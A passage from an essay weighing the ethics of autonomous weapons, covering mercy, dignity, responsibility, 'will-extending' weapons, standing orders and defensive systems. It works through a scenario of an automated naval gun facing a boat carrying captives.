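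Their main example comes from George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War, which Walzer also discusses. Orwell saw a half-dressed enemy soldier running along the top of a trench, holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell didn't shoot, partly because of the trousers, which made the man "visibly a fellow-creature".

Soldiers act out of rage as well as compassion, so Shany and Shereshevsky base their argument on a soldier's ability to choose, whatever the motive. They think human dignity depends partly on the sense that nobody's fate is settled in advance, and that facing a machine removes that sense. But it is hard to see why an open outcome should be valuable in itself, since the captives on the boat would surely prefer a gun that was certain to spare them to an officer who might spare them.

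Shany and Shereshevsky concede that machines that greatly reduced suffering might justify giving up human control, and that their argument would weaken if engineers built machines that held back when the law allowed them to fire. A commander can already impose a simple version of this restraint by forbidding a gun to engage targets that it could lawfully attack. Arkin's governor went further by holding fire unless a rule required the attack. Neither the commander's restriction nor the governor could respond, as Orwell did, to something that nobody would have thought to put in a rule.

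Restraint is also riskier in defense. Orwell gave up one shot at a man who was no immediate danger to him, while an officer who spares the boat may lose 200 shipmates who had no say in the decision. The argument is more persuasive once the danger has passed. If the boat's engine dies at 600 meters, the attackers aboard may still be lawful targets, but an officer could choose to let them drift, whereas a gun programmed to destroy hostile craft would keep firing.

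### Which objections could better technology answer?

At the *Spotlight Session on Autonomous Weapons Systems at ICRC 34th International Conference* (2024), a speaker gave three reasons these weapons are horrifying: machines have their own ideas about whom to harm, people have no part in the decision, and machines don't know enough to be accurate. Better sensors and software would mainly help with accuracy. The table shows whether they would also help with the objections above.

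| Objection | What would answer it | Could better technology provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| The gun mistakes innocent people for attackers | Fewer errors than officers make, for every type of boat | Yes, though the navy would have to prove it |
| Nobody can fairly answer for the deaths | Named officers, reviews and compensation | Only partly, by making the gun more predictable and recording what it did |
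| Moral judgment doesn't reduce to rules | Good decisions in cases that nobody planned for | Perhaps, but testing could never cover every case |
| A machine can't act for the right reasons | A machine with real moral understanding, or proof that only people's reasons matter | Not by improving accuracy |
| A machine can't understand a life's value | The same | Not by improving accuracy |
| A machine removes the freedom to show mercy | Settings that hold fire more often than the law requires | Partly, but the mercy would still follow a program |

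Giving a machine real moral understanding might defeat the purpose of using it in place of a soldier. Sparrow argues that a machine capable of suffering and of bearing responsibility would be a person in the moral sense, so sending it to war would just put a different person in danger.

Public opinion surveys can mix these objections together. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a nine-country survey, tries to isolate opposition on principle. For example, respondents say whether they agree that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. Someone could agree with that and still accept Trophy destroying a rocket.

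### Does a person always decide?

Heller replies to the dignity argument that when an autonomous weapon kills, "a human has decided to kill", namely whoever determined what it would target. *Warfare* similarly suggests that the person who chose to use the weapon may be a better candidate for blame than the weapon itself. If they are right, the question of delegation largely disappears, because nobody has handed over the decision.

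*Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (Wood, 2026) develops this position in the most detail. Suppose a soldier wants to destroy every armored vehicle in one square of the map and has a weapon that can't tell tanks from bulldozers. The soldier sends it at night, when construction crews are unlikely to be working. The soldier knows it might still hit a bulldozer and accepts that risk, much like a soldier who throws a grenade into a building where civilians might be hiding. Wood calls such a weapon "will-extending" because it carries out what its user wants. The user is in the "policy loop", where people choose the rules, but not in the "firing loop", where the weapon applies them.

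Wood contrasts this with "will-offloading", in which people defer to a machine's recommendations instead of using their own judgment. On this view, an officer who always presses "fire" when the screen shows 94 percent may have less control than a crew that carefully chose its gun's settings and then let it fire alone. That seems right, because requiring approval doesn't guarantee that anyone has made a decision. The experiment in which people reversed their answers to agree with a robot's random advice gives this view some support.

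Choosing a rule for the gun doesn't guarantee that a person decided to kill the five people on the boat. "Decided" could mean that a person's actions led to their deaths, that a person is responsible for those deaths, or that a person considered those five and concluded that killing them was justified. Someone set the rule and switched the gun on, so a person's actions did lead to the deaths, and someone is usually responsible. But that person may not have considered those five people at all.

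In one of Wood's examples, a man has a smart thermostat that keeps his office comfortable for him, and he forgets that a visiting colleague will fall ill in the cold. Wood argues that the thermostat is still under the man's control, and that the man has failed in his duty to the colleague. That description is fair, but it means that a weapon can be under control even if nobody has thought about the person it harms. Wood does require users to understand a weapon well enough to foresee what it will do, and he excludes weapons that keep learning in the field. He also says that his argument isn't a positive case for using autonomous weapons.

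Heller's claim is broader. Heller quotes with approval a passage that treats the machine as an instrument of its developers and users even when they could not have foreseen its behavior. If "a human has decided to kill" covers deaths nobody foresaw, it can't show that anyone made the judgment Heyns and Asaro ask for. The problem grows as software relies less on explicit rules. In the drone simulation by Ullah and colleagues, language models ignored intruders disguised as birds, although nobody had written a rule telling them to.

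### Captives whom no one foresaw

A rule can protect people its writers never considered, as long as it depends on something the gun can detect. For example, a crew thinking only of fishermen might write the rule "Never fire automatically at a boat with people visible on deck." That rule would also protect captives and refugees on deck, but not people hidden below.

"Fire at any small craft inside 500 meters" also applies to captives no one foresaw, but with much worse results. One test of whether the rule reflects the judgment of the people who wrote it is to show them the picture of the five figures and ask whether they still want the gun to fire. If they say they would have made an exception, they never decided to kill people in that situation. But they might stand by the rule. A crew could discuss crowded boats at length and conclude that sparing them would be too dangerous for the ship.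 The crew would then have made a decision about captives in general, though still not about these five.

Heyns doubts that a general decision is enough. Proportionality depends on the circumstances of each attack, which is a reason not to have one algorithm supply all the answers in advance. Precautions may also require a last-minute change of plan. Heyns accepts that a commander who sends a weapon to an area with no civilians has made the necessary judgments from the "wider loop". But this reasoning applies to the captives only if the commander had good reason to think that nobody like them would be there, and a commander is unlikely to have such a reason in a harbor.

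#### How standing orders differ

Commanders have long made decisions about people they will never see. A captain might order sailors to fire on any boat that crosses a line while the port is closed, and be asleep when they fire. If that is acceptable, it may seem odd to object when the captain programs an automated gun to apply the same rule.

But a sailor who sees children on deck can wake the captain or fire a warning burst instead of firing on the vessel, and must refuse an order that is plainly unlawful. The captain can therefore leave many exceptions out of the sailor's orders, while an automated gun has only the exceptions someone has built into it.

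Discretion can also be dangerous. The Tor operator in Tehran was supposed to get permission before firing but shot down the airliner without it. Discretion is also of little use to a sailor who has five seconds to decide, in the dark, after months of drills in firing when a target crosses the line. That sailor will probably do much the same as the gun, but more slowly. Standing orders are better than a gun's settings only if the person carrying them out has time to think and permission to depart from them.

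### Is defense special?

The case for automatic fire at munitions is strong. A rocket carries no one whose life the defender must weigh, it will probably kill someone if it gets through, and no person can react in time. Intercepting it usually makes the people underneath safer, even with the risk from debris. Simpson and Müller compare autonomous weapons to a dam above a valley that often floods. The dam might burst, but the villagers are still better off if they are less likely to drown than they were before it was built. The comparison suits a missile defense over a city particularly well.

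Most objections to delegation hardly apply when the target is not a person. There is no one to spare, as Orwell spared an enemy soldier, and no one being targeted by a machine that does not value their life, which is the concern of the dignity argument. Bystanders can still die, but the officers who use the system can answer for that risk, as they can with artillery. Wood calls many anti-missile and vehicle protection systems unobjectionable and criticizes definitions of human control that would rule them out.

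When people are aboard the target, the danger may be just as great and the time to respond just as short, but the rest of the argument fails because there are lives to weigh and firing makes the captives less safe. Firing might be justified if everyone aboard were an attacker who had given up the right not to be attacked, but the gun can't establish that. Automatic fire on the boat therefore needs a separate justification.

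Automatic fire may be justifiable in a narrow set of cases. Suppose the port is closed, the navy has cleared the harbor of civilian boats, explosive boats have attacked twice that week, and another comes out from behind a freighter at 500 meters. If the crew has good reason to think there are no civilians aboard and no officer could judge the boat in five seconds, automatic fire may be the least bad option. It would be much harder to justify against the boat that turns at 900 meters, because an officer has 24 seconds to look at the deck.

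Ramos would draw the line partly by environment, allowing that autonomous weapons may work in the open ocean, at high altitude or in structured airspace, but not in close combat among civilians. This is sensible, but someone still needs to ask who is aboard a target, even in an uncluttered environment. Iran Air 655 was flying over open water when the Vincennes shot it down.

Lack of time is also a risky basis for an exception, because armed forces help to create the time pressure. Sparrow predicted in 2007 that combat would become too fast for people to make vital decisions, and that once one country removed human oversight, others would have a powerful incentive to follow. If speed alone justified automatic fire, every faster weapon would widen the exception. Limiting the exception to targets with nobody aboard would avoid this, provided that a remotely steered boat with captives tied to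 its rail counted as having people aboard. Ships would then be more exposed to crewed boats that appear at very short range, and navies would have to rely on barriers, more distance, or an officer who was already watching.
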